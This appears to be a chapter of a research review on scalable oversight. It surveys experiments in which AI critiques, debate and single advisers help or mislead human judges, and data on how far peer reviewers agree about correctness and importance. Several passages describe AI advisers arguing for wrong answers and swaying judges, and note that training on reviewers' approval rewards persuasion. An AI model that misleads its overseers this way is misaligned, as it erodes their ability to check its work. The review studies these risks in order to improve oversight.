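Two teams at OpenAI tested help that points out flaws, the kind theory favours. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers to write criticisms of short summaries. Some labellers worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms written by a model. To have known flaws to test against, the experimenters had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's help. The experimenters did not measure how often an expert would have found it.

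An assistant that makes many criticisms could produce this result by persuading labellers to accept invalid ones. The people who had written the misleading summaries therefore checked the labellers' criticisms. They judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Labellers with assistance therefore found more real faults while making roughly the same proportion of invalid criticisms as those without it.

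McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested assisted review of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and a model called CriticGPT learned to describe such bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. With CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than they did alone, but no more comprehensive than the ones CriticGPT wrote unaided. The reviewers helped by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

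CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the report found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second contractors who saw no report found faults that serious in only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference must arise because CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, but picking them out is itself useful to a reviewer with limited time.

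All these bugs were in short programs, and McAleese and colleagues did not test faults spread over many lines, which are harder to point to and explain. They also noticed that contractors comparing two critiques agreed with each other less when there was no recorded bug to check the critiques against. Training on those comparisons produced worse critics, so even on code, human labels were less useful without a recorded bug.

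### Why the debate experiments disagree

In a debate, two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

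A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) seemed to show the opposite. Judges who could not see the story reached 84% accuracy when two people debated its meaning, and 74% when they heard from a single person. Experimenters call the single-adviser setup *consultancy*, and usually assign the adviser to argue for the right answer only half the time. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges in 40% of cases. When AI systems replaced the human debaters and advisers, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI debaters of the time rarely engaged with each other's arguments, and they defended wrong answers so badly that judges were not fooled.

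Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who had none, while the 2023 experiment compared two kinds of argument, debate and advice from a single adviser. Debate can beat a single adviser because it helps judges, or because listening to an adviser who is wrong half the time harms their judgment.

Debate's benefit also depends on whether the judge can read the evidence. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped when the story was hidden from the judge, but that the advantage weakened when the judge could read it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters bringing up passages the judge has not seen. A reviewer of a research proposal has the proposal but usually has not read the surrounding literature, so debate might help by bringing in earlier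 papers.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that specialists had checked against scientific papers. Each person gave a verdict, spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser, then gave a final verdict. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with the single adviser.

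The seven-point rise better measures what debate contributes because it compares judges with their own earlier verdicts. Sceptics gained as much as people with mainstream views, which is encouraging for any panel whose members start with different prejudices. But the debaters had reference sources and the judges did not, so the gain may also have come from the evidence the debaters supplied.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate where the judge could see everything, on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judges were AI models, and the debaters were stronger ones. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. In those pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's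 claims. In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and they leave open whether it extends to tasks that no program can check. Still, it suggests a difficulty for judging importance. If a critic tells a first-year student that a problem is a dead end, the student may be unable to check the claim and have to take the critic's word for it.

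### An answer that is right three times in four

In much of the work on debate, the adviser was wrong half the time. Real AI systems are usually right, which makes their mistakes harder to notice. Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments to reflect this, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the AI system was right three times out of four. Participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

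The first experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, a large improvement for a sandwiching experiment. But a participant who always copied the chatbot's answer would have scored 75%.

Reading both arguments brought no overall advantage, but it made people less inclined to follow the chatbot, and they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. The comparison on those questions was not planned in advance, and they made up only a quarter of the total, so the result is tentative. They are still the right place to look for a benefit, because an overseer's job is to catch the chatbot's errors.

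Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot had favoured the wrong one when asked beforehand. In 20, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Contradictions are a helpful clue with a weak model, but a system that is wrong without contradicting itself doesn't provide that clue.

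For the second experiment, the team recruited people more carefully and gave them much more time. A hundred and six freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested looking into to check its answer.

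The lists did not help. People with the lists scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. The lists seemed to do slight harm in the first wave of participants, but not in the second, which had better instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This group was too small and too loosely chosen to show that seeing the AI's answer held people back, but it does show that some non-experts could answer far more questions correctly than the typical assisted participant did.

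The most worrying result is that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. In a sample Lojban question, GPT-4 compared two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both began the same way, so confirming that the opening words meant "at the funeral" would not have helped a participant choose between them, but it might well have made the participant trust GPT-4's answer more.

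Reviewers of research could make the same mistake on a larger scale. An assistant might argue that a proposal is important by citing ten accurate statements about the field and one doubtful forecast that the whole argument depends on. Checking the ten statements would take a reviewer most of an afternoon and would not test the forecast.

The test did not push GPT-4 especially hard to persuade. Recchia and colleagues point out that Roger, in 2024, defined a stricter version in which training rewards the adviser for making evaluators believe it. They also report that judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered the judges' accuracy because those advisers still argued for the wrong answer half the time. Training a system on reviewers' approval would similarly reward it for convincing them.

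### Showing the evidence and withholding the verdict

One way to keep people from relying too heavily on an AI system's conclusion is to hide it from them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried this with people checking the accuracy of sentences written by an AI model. Their AI fact-checker judged 88% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75% for a typical person. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, it was right only 60% of the time, and people did better.

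They showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on these sentences. Unaided raters got 69% right. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations got 73%, and this was the only help that significantly improved accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled out. Two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored them.

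Quotations helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A relevant quotation can be useful even if the system that found it drew the wrong conclusion.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict on the sentences where it was confident and the majority vote of raters who saw quoted evidence on the rest. This combination was right 91% of the time, compared with 89% when the raters were unaided. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the quotations, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and some of the assisted raters may have had practice since. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Assistance that helps new raters may therefore hinder the same people a few weeks later. The answer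 key was also imperfect, because it came from other human raters, although careful ones.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more favourable results for court paperwork. Default judgments are rulings that a court may make when the person being sued does not respond. Reviewers checked debt cases against seven requirements. With AI assistance, they identified problems at least as precisely on every requirement as they did without it, and missed no more problems on six of the seven. Accuracy improved most on the date of the last payment, the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, and the debtor's address. An assistant can find each of these facts in a document, and a person can quickly confirm it.

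The table gives human judges' accuracy before and after assistance, or in comparable groups, for the experiments that reported it. For summaries, it gives the share of planted flaws that people found. A dash means the experimenters reported no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Task | Help | People alone | AI alone | People with help | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | Chatbot | 57% | 57–66% | 75% | 90% |
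| Bowman and colleagues | Stories, five minutes | Chatbot | 49% | 59–67% | 77% | 94% |
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted flaws in summaries | AI criticisms | 27% | – | 45% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | AI debate | 63% | – | 70% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | One AI adviser | 61% | – | 60% | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Law, medicine, Lojban | Chatbot | 55% | 75% | 71% | – |
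| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Law, surgery, Lojban, with web research | AI answer | 73% | 75% | 74% | – |
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences the AI was unsure about | Quotations | 69% | 60% | 73% | – |

The largest gain, 28 points, came on the long stories, where the chatbot had the full text but people had no time to read all of it. People with help beat the AI system only where it was weak, either because it was an early model or because the experimenters had selected its least certain answers. Most of the experimenters did not measure how well experts score, so we don't know how much of the gap between unassisted people and experts the help closed.

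### Changing a verdict and improving it

Without an answer key, an experimenter can see that assistance changed people's verdicts but not whether it improved them. Changed verdicts can be misleading evidence of improvement, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where the single AI adviser argued for a side chosen at random.

In 223 sessions the adviser argued against the judge's first answer. When the adviser was right, 75% of the judges switched to the correct answer, but 51% abandoned a correct answer when the adviser was wrong. Overall, the adviser changed about 60% of verdicts, and the judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. An experimenter without the answer key would have seen that the adviser strongly influenced the judges and might well have reported a success.

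Influence is also a poor measure of which form of help is better. Across all sessions, the single adviser changed more than a third of the answers and debate changed about a quarter, but only debate made people more accurate. Confidence is a poor measure too. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the help, confidence rose about twice as much with the adviser as with debate.

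An assistant can make raters agree more often without making their judgments more accurate. Suppose two people choose between pairs of research proposals by guessing, so they agree half the time. Both are then given the same assistant, which also guesses, and each independently accepts its choice on 60% of pairs. They both accept on 36% of pairs, where they always agree. On the other 64% they agree half the time. Their agreement rate rises from 50% to 68%, but their choices are still no better than chance.

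Assigning the adviser a side at random does suggest a partial test that needs no answer key. An experimenter could have an assistant argue for proposal A to some judges and for proposal B to others. If most judges prefer whichever proposal the assistant argued for, they are learning little about the proposals from its arguments. If most prefer A whichever side they heard, their preference depends on something about A and not only on the assistant's arguments. That may be real importance or a fashion the judges share, so passing the test would not prove much, though failing it would be informative.

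Assisted judges have trouble with questions of interpretation even when those questions have an official answer. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found the chatbot more useful for facts about a story than for questions such as what its message was. The more open the question, the more the chatbot invented details or relied on weak hints in the text. Current models read far better than that 2022 model. But the participants' best way to check its answers was to ask for a quotation and find it in the story, and this seldom works for a story's message because few stories state it outright.

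One kind of help draws out what the person already wants instead of supplying a verdict. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to people who want a website built but cannot write a professional specification. Their system breaks the project into small decisions and asks the user to pick or rank options. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the answers to decide what to ask next.

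When GPT-5 wrote the specification, the result met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55% and 36%. Another AI model simulated most of the users, answering from the full list of requirements. The experiment therefore shows that small questions are a good way to extract preferences from someone who has them.

A similar system might help with the part of importance that depends on values. A reviewer could state how many modest results are worth one that changes a field, and the system could flag scores that contradict the answer. This would make the reviewer more consistent, but a first-year student who has never thought about that trade-off would have to make up an answer, and the system would then check the student's scores against it.

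### Near neighbours of importance

Some of the experiments with answer keys touched on importance in a small way, because a reviewer must decide which flaws matter and which questions are worth pursuing. In the work on summaries by Saunders and colleagues, labellers rated the severity of each flaw they reported. With assistance, they reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. Most of the model's criticisms were that a summary had left something out. An omission is easy to confirm against the text, but whether it matters depends on what the summary is for.

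Nobody checked the severity ratings against an independent standard. The team first asked labellers to compare answers, a task closer to choosing between proposals, but found it harder to work with and switched to finding flaws.

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 came closer to judging direction. It marked each question in the lists of research questions as high, medium or low priority, to show people where to spend their twenty minutes. These marks were a weak guide. Specialists thought that only about half of the high-priority questions were likely to lead a non-expert anywhere useful, compared with about 40% of all the questions.

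Yet whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, the specialists found at least one question on the list that could have helped expose the mistake. People with the lists did no better on those cases than people without them. Those with the lists may have pursued the wrong questions, run out of time, or misread what they found. Whatever the reason, having a good question among several poor ones was not enough. Someone choosing among research proposals is in much the same position, with months of work at stake and no specialist to say afterwards which proposal was useful.

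None of these experimenters helped the same people judge both whether a piece of research was correct and whether it was important. Existing experimental designs would suffice for this. Non-experts could read pairs of short papers and say which paper in each pair contained a planted error and which addressed the more important question. A random half of the non-experts would get an assistant that showed evidence but not its verdict. Researchers could then score the answers about correctness against the planted errors, and the answers about importance against the judgments of a panel of specialists, polled separately.

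If assistance helped raters find errors but not rate importance, the experimenter would still have to rule out that the specialists' labels were too noisy to show a gain. If it appeared to help with both, the experimenter would have to compare the assisted raters' choices with the assistant's own. Raters who merely copied a model that was good at predicting specialists would seem to have become better at judging importance, but the developer could get the same ratings from the model directly, without paying the raters.

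## How far raters agree on correctness and on importance

In most of the available data, experts disagree about whether research is correct about as much as they disagree about whether it is important. Peer review is a good place to measure this, because journals and conferences collect several expert verdicts on each of thousands of papers. Editors of economics journals seem to expect more agreement on correctness. According to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018), they find it fairly straightforward to check whether a paper is technically correct, and call judging its importance "the hardest decision". If experts did mostly agree on correctness, they could supply reliable labels for it, and only their labels for importance would be noisy.

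### Reviewers who judge validity alone

The Public Library of Science founded *PLOS ONE* in 2006 to publish any valid research, however minor or unsurprising. The journal tells reviewers to judge only scientific validity. Teplitskiy and colleagues examined its reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012. Each reviewer recommended acceptance, minor revision, major revision or rejection. In the first round, before reviewers had seen each other's recommendations, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.193).

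If differences of taste caused most of the disagreement in ordinary peer review, reviewers who leave taste aside should agree more. Teplitskiy and colleagues compare their figure with a 2010 meta-analysis by Bornmann and colleagues, which covered 48 studies of manuscript review and found an average of 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, another measure corrected for chance. By that comparison, the *PLOS ONE* reviewers agreed about as much as reviewers elsewhere. On the intraclass correlation, which gives partial credit for near misses, they agreed considerably less, scoring 0.19 against an average of 0.34 in the meta-analysis.

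Teplitskiy and colleagues cannot rule out that some reviewers ignored the instructions and marked down work that bored them. The four options also measure more than validity, because two reviewers can notice the same missing control experiment and one may ask for a major revision while the other rejects the paper.

Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that scientists often disagree about what counts as valid. Neuroscientists, for example, dispute whether studying single neurons can explain how networks of them behave, and how far findings in mice apply to people. Researchers who share a view on such questions tend to work together, so the team measured how close each reviewer was to a manuscript's authors in the network of people who have written papers together. Each step closer went with a score about 0.11 points more favourable on a scale from 1 to 4. Reviewers who had once written a paper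 with one of the authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for the most distant reviewers. Favouritism could explain why former co-authors were generous, but it does not easily explain why co-authors of co-authors, who had little to gain, were kinder than complete strangers.

However, these ties and the reviewer's prominence together account for less than 1% of the variation among scores given to the same manuscript. Co-authorship is a crude sign of intellectual allegiance, so schools of thought may matter more than this figure suggests, but that is a conjecture.

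Comparing one journal with others has a further problem, because chance-corrected agreement falls when the papers are similar in quality. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found a clear case at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Between 2023 and 2025, the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.245 to 0.193. Yet reviewers of the same paper were slightly closer together than before. The reason is that the correlation depends on two quantities:

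correlation = variance between papers ÷ (variance between papers + variance among reviews of one paper)

The variance among reviews of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers received clearly high scores. The figure at *PLOS ONE* may be low partly because the manuscripts were similar in quality. A fairer test has the same reviewers score the same papers on both correctness and importance.

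### Soundness and excitement at ACL 2023

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) came close to such a test in 2023, when it introduced separate scores for soundness and excitement and told reviewers not to consider novelty or excitement when scoring soundness. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for 3,847 papers with three reviewers each. Alpha was 0.318 for soundness and 0.311 for excitement, a difference well within the margin of error.

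Splitting the score did not make reviewers more consistent either. Two related conferences that used a single overall score had alphas of 0.318 and 0.348. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, found 0.34 for overall ratings at ICLR and 0.24 at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), so about 0.3 seems normal in this part of computer science.

ACL's reviewers agreed more often on soundness than on excitement. Rogers and colleagues sorted the scores into positive and negative and found that all three reviewers were on the same side for 54% of papers on soundness and 44% on excitement. Among accepted papers, the figures were 77% and 37%.

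Agreement by chance explains why these raw figures differ while the alphas do not. Suppose two reviewers each call 85 of 100 papers sound, and they agree on 82 papers, 76 as sound and 6 as unsound. If each had picked 85 papers at random, they would have agreed on about 74.5, because 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. They beat chance by 7.5 points out of a possible 25.5, so their corrected agreement is about 0.3. Now suppose each calls 50 papers exciting and they agree on 65. Chance would give 50, so they beat it by 15 points out of a possible 50, which is also 0.3.

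The table sets this example beside the ACL results, converted from three reviewers to a pair.

| Question | Positive verdicts | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, sound? | 85% | 74.5% | 82% | 0.29 |
| Example, exciting? | 50% | 50% | 65% | 0.30 |
| ACL 2023, sound? | 73% | 60% | 69% | 0.22 |
| ACL 2023, exciting? | 43% | 51% | 62% | 0.23 |

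The ACL figures in the table are lower than 0.3 because sorting scores into positive and negative throws away information.

The raw figure shows an author how often a second reviewer would overturn the first, but someone who wants labels that separate good papers from bad ones needs the corrected figure. In the example, the reviewers agree 82% of the time, but most of that agreement is on papers that neither doubted. When one reviewer calls a paper unsound, the other agrees only 6 times out of 15.

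ACL's accepted papers are an extreme case. All three reviewers agreed about soundness on 77% of them, but alpha was 0.032, indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers had called these papers sound about 91% of the time, and reviewers who gave that verdict at random, at the same rate, would be unanimous on just over 76%. The conference had already rejected many of the papers with low scores, so little variation remained for reviewers to agree about.

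Rogers and colleagues take the high raw agreement on accepted papers as a sign that it helps to ask specific questions with more objective criteria. But the order reverses among rejected papers, where reviewers were unanimous on excitement for 50% of papers and on soundness for 37% (their overall totals imply 33%). In both groups, reviewers were unanimous more often on the question with the more lopsided answers.

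The alphas may also be similar because reviewers did not judge the two criteria separately. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68. Rogers and colleagues point out that few people would find unsound work exciting, which must explain some of the correlation. Reviewers who dislike a paper may also mark it down on both criteria. If so, both alphas partly measure agreement on an overall impression, and we learn less about either criterion.

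Novelty scores show signs of the same problem. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical "novelty and significance" separately. For each rating, *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) uses the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers strongly agreed. High-rated papers were accepted and low-rated ones rejected in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. A good match is expected in such clear cases, but many original papers have bad experiments, so a match this close suggests that reviewers who want to reject a paper also call it unoriginal.

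Other data by criterion also show no consistent advantage for correctness. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite older studies in the physical and life sciences in which reviewers agreed no better on methods than on significance or interest to readers. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), a panel rated AI-made analyses of health data. Agreement (alpha) was 0.475 for statistical validity, 0.372 for plausibility and 0.349 for reproducibility. All three concern correctness in some way, yet the gaps between them are much larger than ACL's gap between soundness and excitement. The panel agreed most on how an analysis handled its limitations (0.579) and on presentation (0.508), perhaps because a reader can see both on the page.

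### Two committees for the same papers

Conferences combine several reviewers' opinions and let the reviewers discuss them, which might cancel out much of the disagreement. The organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, tested this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

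*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results when the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other had accepted. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35% and rejected 77% of each other's choices. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021, so whole committees, after discussion, were about as consistent as individual ACL reviewers.

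The two committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this choice may be more subjective because it depends on factors such as interest to a broad audience. That would fit the view that people disagree especially about importance. The stricter cut-off could also explain some of the disagreement. It tends to reduce agreement even when everybody has the same taste, because a small error in a score can move a paper off a short list.

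Cortes and Lawrence tried to find out where the inconsistency came from by splitting each 2014 score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general harshness + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for the part of the score that a paper's reviewers share, 0.24 for reviewer harshness, and 1.27 for the part particular to one reviewer. That last part is about half of the variation left once harshness is removed. Cortes and Lawrence call it "subjective" and connect it with criteria such as novelty. The model alone cannot support that label, because it does not distinguish a reviewer who overlooks an error in a proof from one who finds the topic dull.

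The 2021 organisers showed the committee chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews, asked about the disagreement, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of answers, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. From the comments, Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that most disputes were borderline cases, real disagreements about a contribution's value or the severity of its limitations, or cases where one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work.

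Fatal errors decided few of the 203 disputes. The organisers accepted a disputed paper unless a committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers on this ground, and the committees could not agree whether the flaws in two more were fatal. Because this standard excludes lesser errors, which must have influenced many other decisions, these figures understate the role of errors. They also omit errors that both committees missed. Still, a perfect error-finder that reported only fatal flaws would have resolved few of these disputes.

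### Junior and experienced reviewers

If two experts agree this little, a less experienced reviewer might agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Data from the 2016 NIPS conference are consistent with this. Shah and colleagues compared groups of reviewers there, and Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*. The organisers had asked each submission's authors to volunteer a reviewer. These volunteers made up about a third of the reviewers, and 70% of them were doctoral students. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of hand-picked reviewers, overall or on any criterion except clarity, which they marked slightly more harshly. The volunteers also agreed with each other about as much as the hand-picked reviewers did.

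Similar averages do not show that juniors and seniors favoured the same papers, since two groups can be equally consistent but have different preferences. They also do not show that the volunteers were good judges, because the experienced reviewers were not very consistent either.

Stelmakh and colleagues recruited less senior reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These were students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, with little or no record of publishing or reviewing. Of the 187 asked to review one unpublished paper each, 134 did. With help from most of the papers' authors, the team chose the 52 best reviews and invited their writers to review for the conference. These novices could ask a senior researcher questions, and they received examples of how to lead a discussion and requests to fix common faults, such as writing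 about the authors instead of the paper.

The senior researchers who oversaw reviewing at ICML rated the novices' reviews at 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 3, and regular reviewers' reviews at 2.08. The novices were also more punctual and more active in discussions, although they rated their own expertise lower. The mentoring took, in total, about half the time that one senior researcher spends overseeing reviews.

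This result is encouraging for the use of junior raters, but the team kept only the best 52 of 134 and did not separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring. The novices' reviews were also two-thirds longer, which may have raised their ratings. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which included a randomised trial of needlessly lengthened reviews, concludes that ratings of reviews suffer from inconsistency and from bias towards irrelevant information, much as ratings of papers do. The main limitation is that nobody compared the novices' views on importance with those of senior reviewers. A good review can be specific, polite and useful to authors without being right about a paper's importance.

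Reviewers' confidence offers another rough test of what expertise adds. Arbuzov and colleagues found that pairs of confident reviewers at ICLR in 2023 agreed more than pairs of unconfident ones. Their model implies correlations of about 0.27 for confident pairs and 0.20 for unconfident pairs that year, and about 0.20 and 0.16 in 2025. If confident reviewers know more about a paper's topic, that knowledge makes them only somewhat more consistent. But at ACL, Rogers and colleagues found almost no connection between reviewers' confidence and their experience.

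### Which disagreements assistance could reduce

Some disagreement is due to missing information, such as a similar earlier paper or an error in a proof that only one committee noticed. Assistance can help most with this kind of disagreement, because it can point out the same paper or error to everyone.

However, giving people each other's information has often changed little. The NeurIPS chairs could see the other committee's reviews, and very few changed their minds, though they may have been defending decisions they had already made. At *PLOS ONE*, reviewers see each other's reports after the first round and authors revise their manuscripts, but agreement was hardly higher in the second and third rounds. Those later rounds no longer included the uncontroversial manuscripts, so this comparison is also imperfect. Assistance might work better if reviewers receive it before they take a position.

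Other disagreement is noise, such as a hasty reading or a different idea of what a score of 6 means. Organisers can adjust scores for a reviewer's general harshness, but harshness made up only about 9% of the variation in scores at NIPS in 2014. Averaging more reviews helps with the rest, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that restoring ICLR 2027 to the previous year's number of reviews per paper would take about fifty working years. In their simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, calculated that going from two reviewers to five would make ICLR's decisions only about 3% more reproducible. They attribute this to the senior people who make the final decisions, whose standards differ however many reviews they read.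 An AI assistant that caught careless misreadings might reduce noise with less human effort.

Discussion reduces disagreement without necessarily improving anyone's judgement. At ICLR in 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated reviewers who changed their scores in the same pattern but learned nothing new about the papers. The correlation between simulated reviews still rose to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation leaves out the possibility that authors' replies correct reviewers' mistakes. But at NeurIPS in 2021, where two committees discussed the same papers separately, the correlation between their average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. It should have risen more if discussion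 had made each committee's scores more accurate.

The remaining disagreement comes from different values, and it affects judgments of soundness as well as excitement. A neuroscientist who doubts that mouse experiments reveal much about people will judge invalid some studies that a colleague accepts, and an assistant can't settle this by pointing to a line in the manuscript. Further experiments may eventually show who was right about soundness. Rogers and colleagues doubt that conferences should even want high agreement on excitement, because a field in which everyone is interested in the same thing may be stagnating.

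## Research proposals judged against expert preferences

Peer reviewers usually judge finished papers. A proposal has no results to check, so its judges rely more on their views of importance, novelty and direction, and they may agree even less than peer reviewers do. Baig and colleagues measured how much judges of proposals agree while building TASTE, the benchmark whose source material includes the proposal about monitoring AI models. They needed expert labels reliable enough to test AI systems against, so they recorded how agreement changed at each stage of collecting the labels.

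### Scoring and discussing 135 proposals

The project began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. It also graded the results, and further rounds of selection left three proposals for each of 45 questions.

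Four of the ten researchers scored each set of three proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from an AI model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. Their instructions were to overlook easily fixed details, such as the choice of dataset, and to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or six minutes per proposal.

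The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour discussing its disagreements on the five questions, and everyone revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a good design because researchers could not raise their measured agreement by persuading their partners.

### What discussion and confidence changed

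The table shows how often a researcher and someone from the other pair preferred the same proposal. The number of comparisons, leaving out ties, is in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Any | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Baig and colleagues found that experts' agreement across all preferences was about chance both before discussion (53%) and after it (49%). Agreement was 68% among the fifth of preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but this compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. The procedure mostly identified the cases on which experts agree, without creating agreement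 on the rest.

The researchers may still have learned from discussion which of their opinions to trust. Before it, their confident preferences matched the other pair's about 7 percentage points more often than their less confident ones did. Afterwards, the difference was 24 points. People may lower their confidence when they hear an objection they can't answer, but keep it if they can. Averaging confident researchers' original scores with their partners' gave 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have had some benefit beyond averaging.

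The evidence for this benefit is weak. Agreement rose from 59% of 70 comparisons before discussion to 68% of 58 afterwards, and chance could easily produce a rise of that size. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and their agreement rate went from 59% across all their preferences before discussion to 62% on the confident ones afterwards. The larger improvements came from the other six people, who supplied the remaining 28 comparisons.

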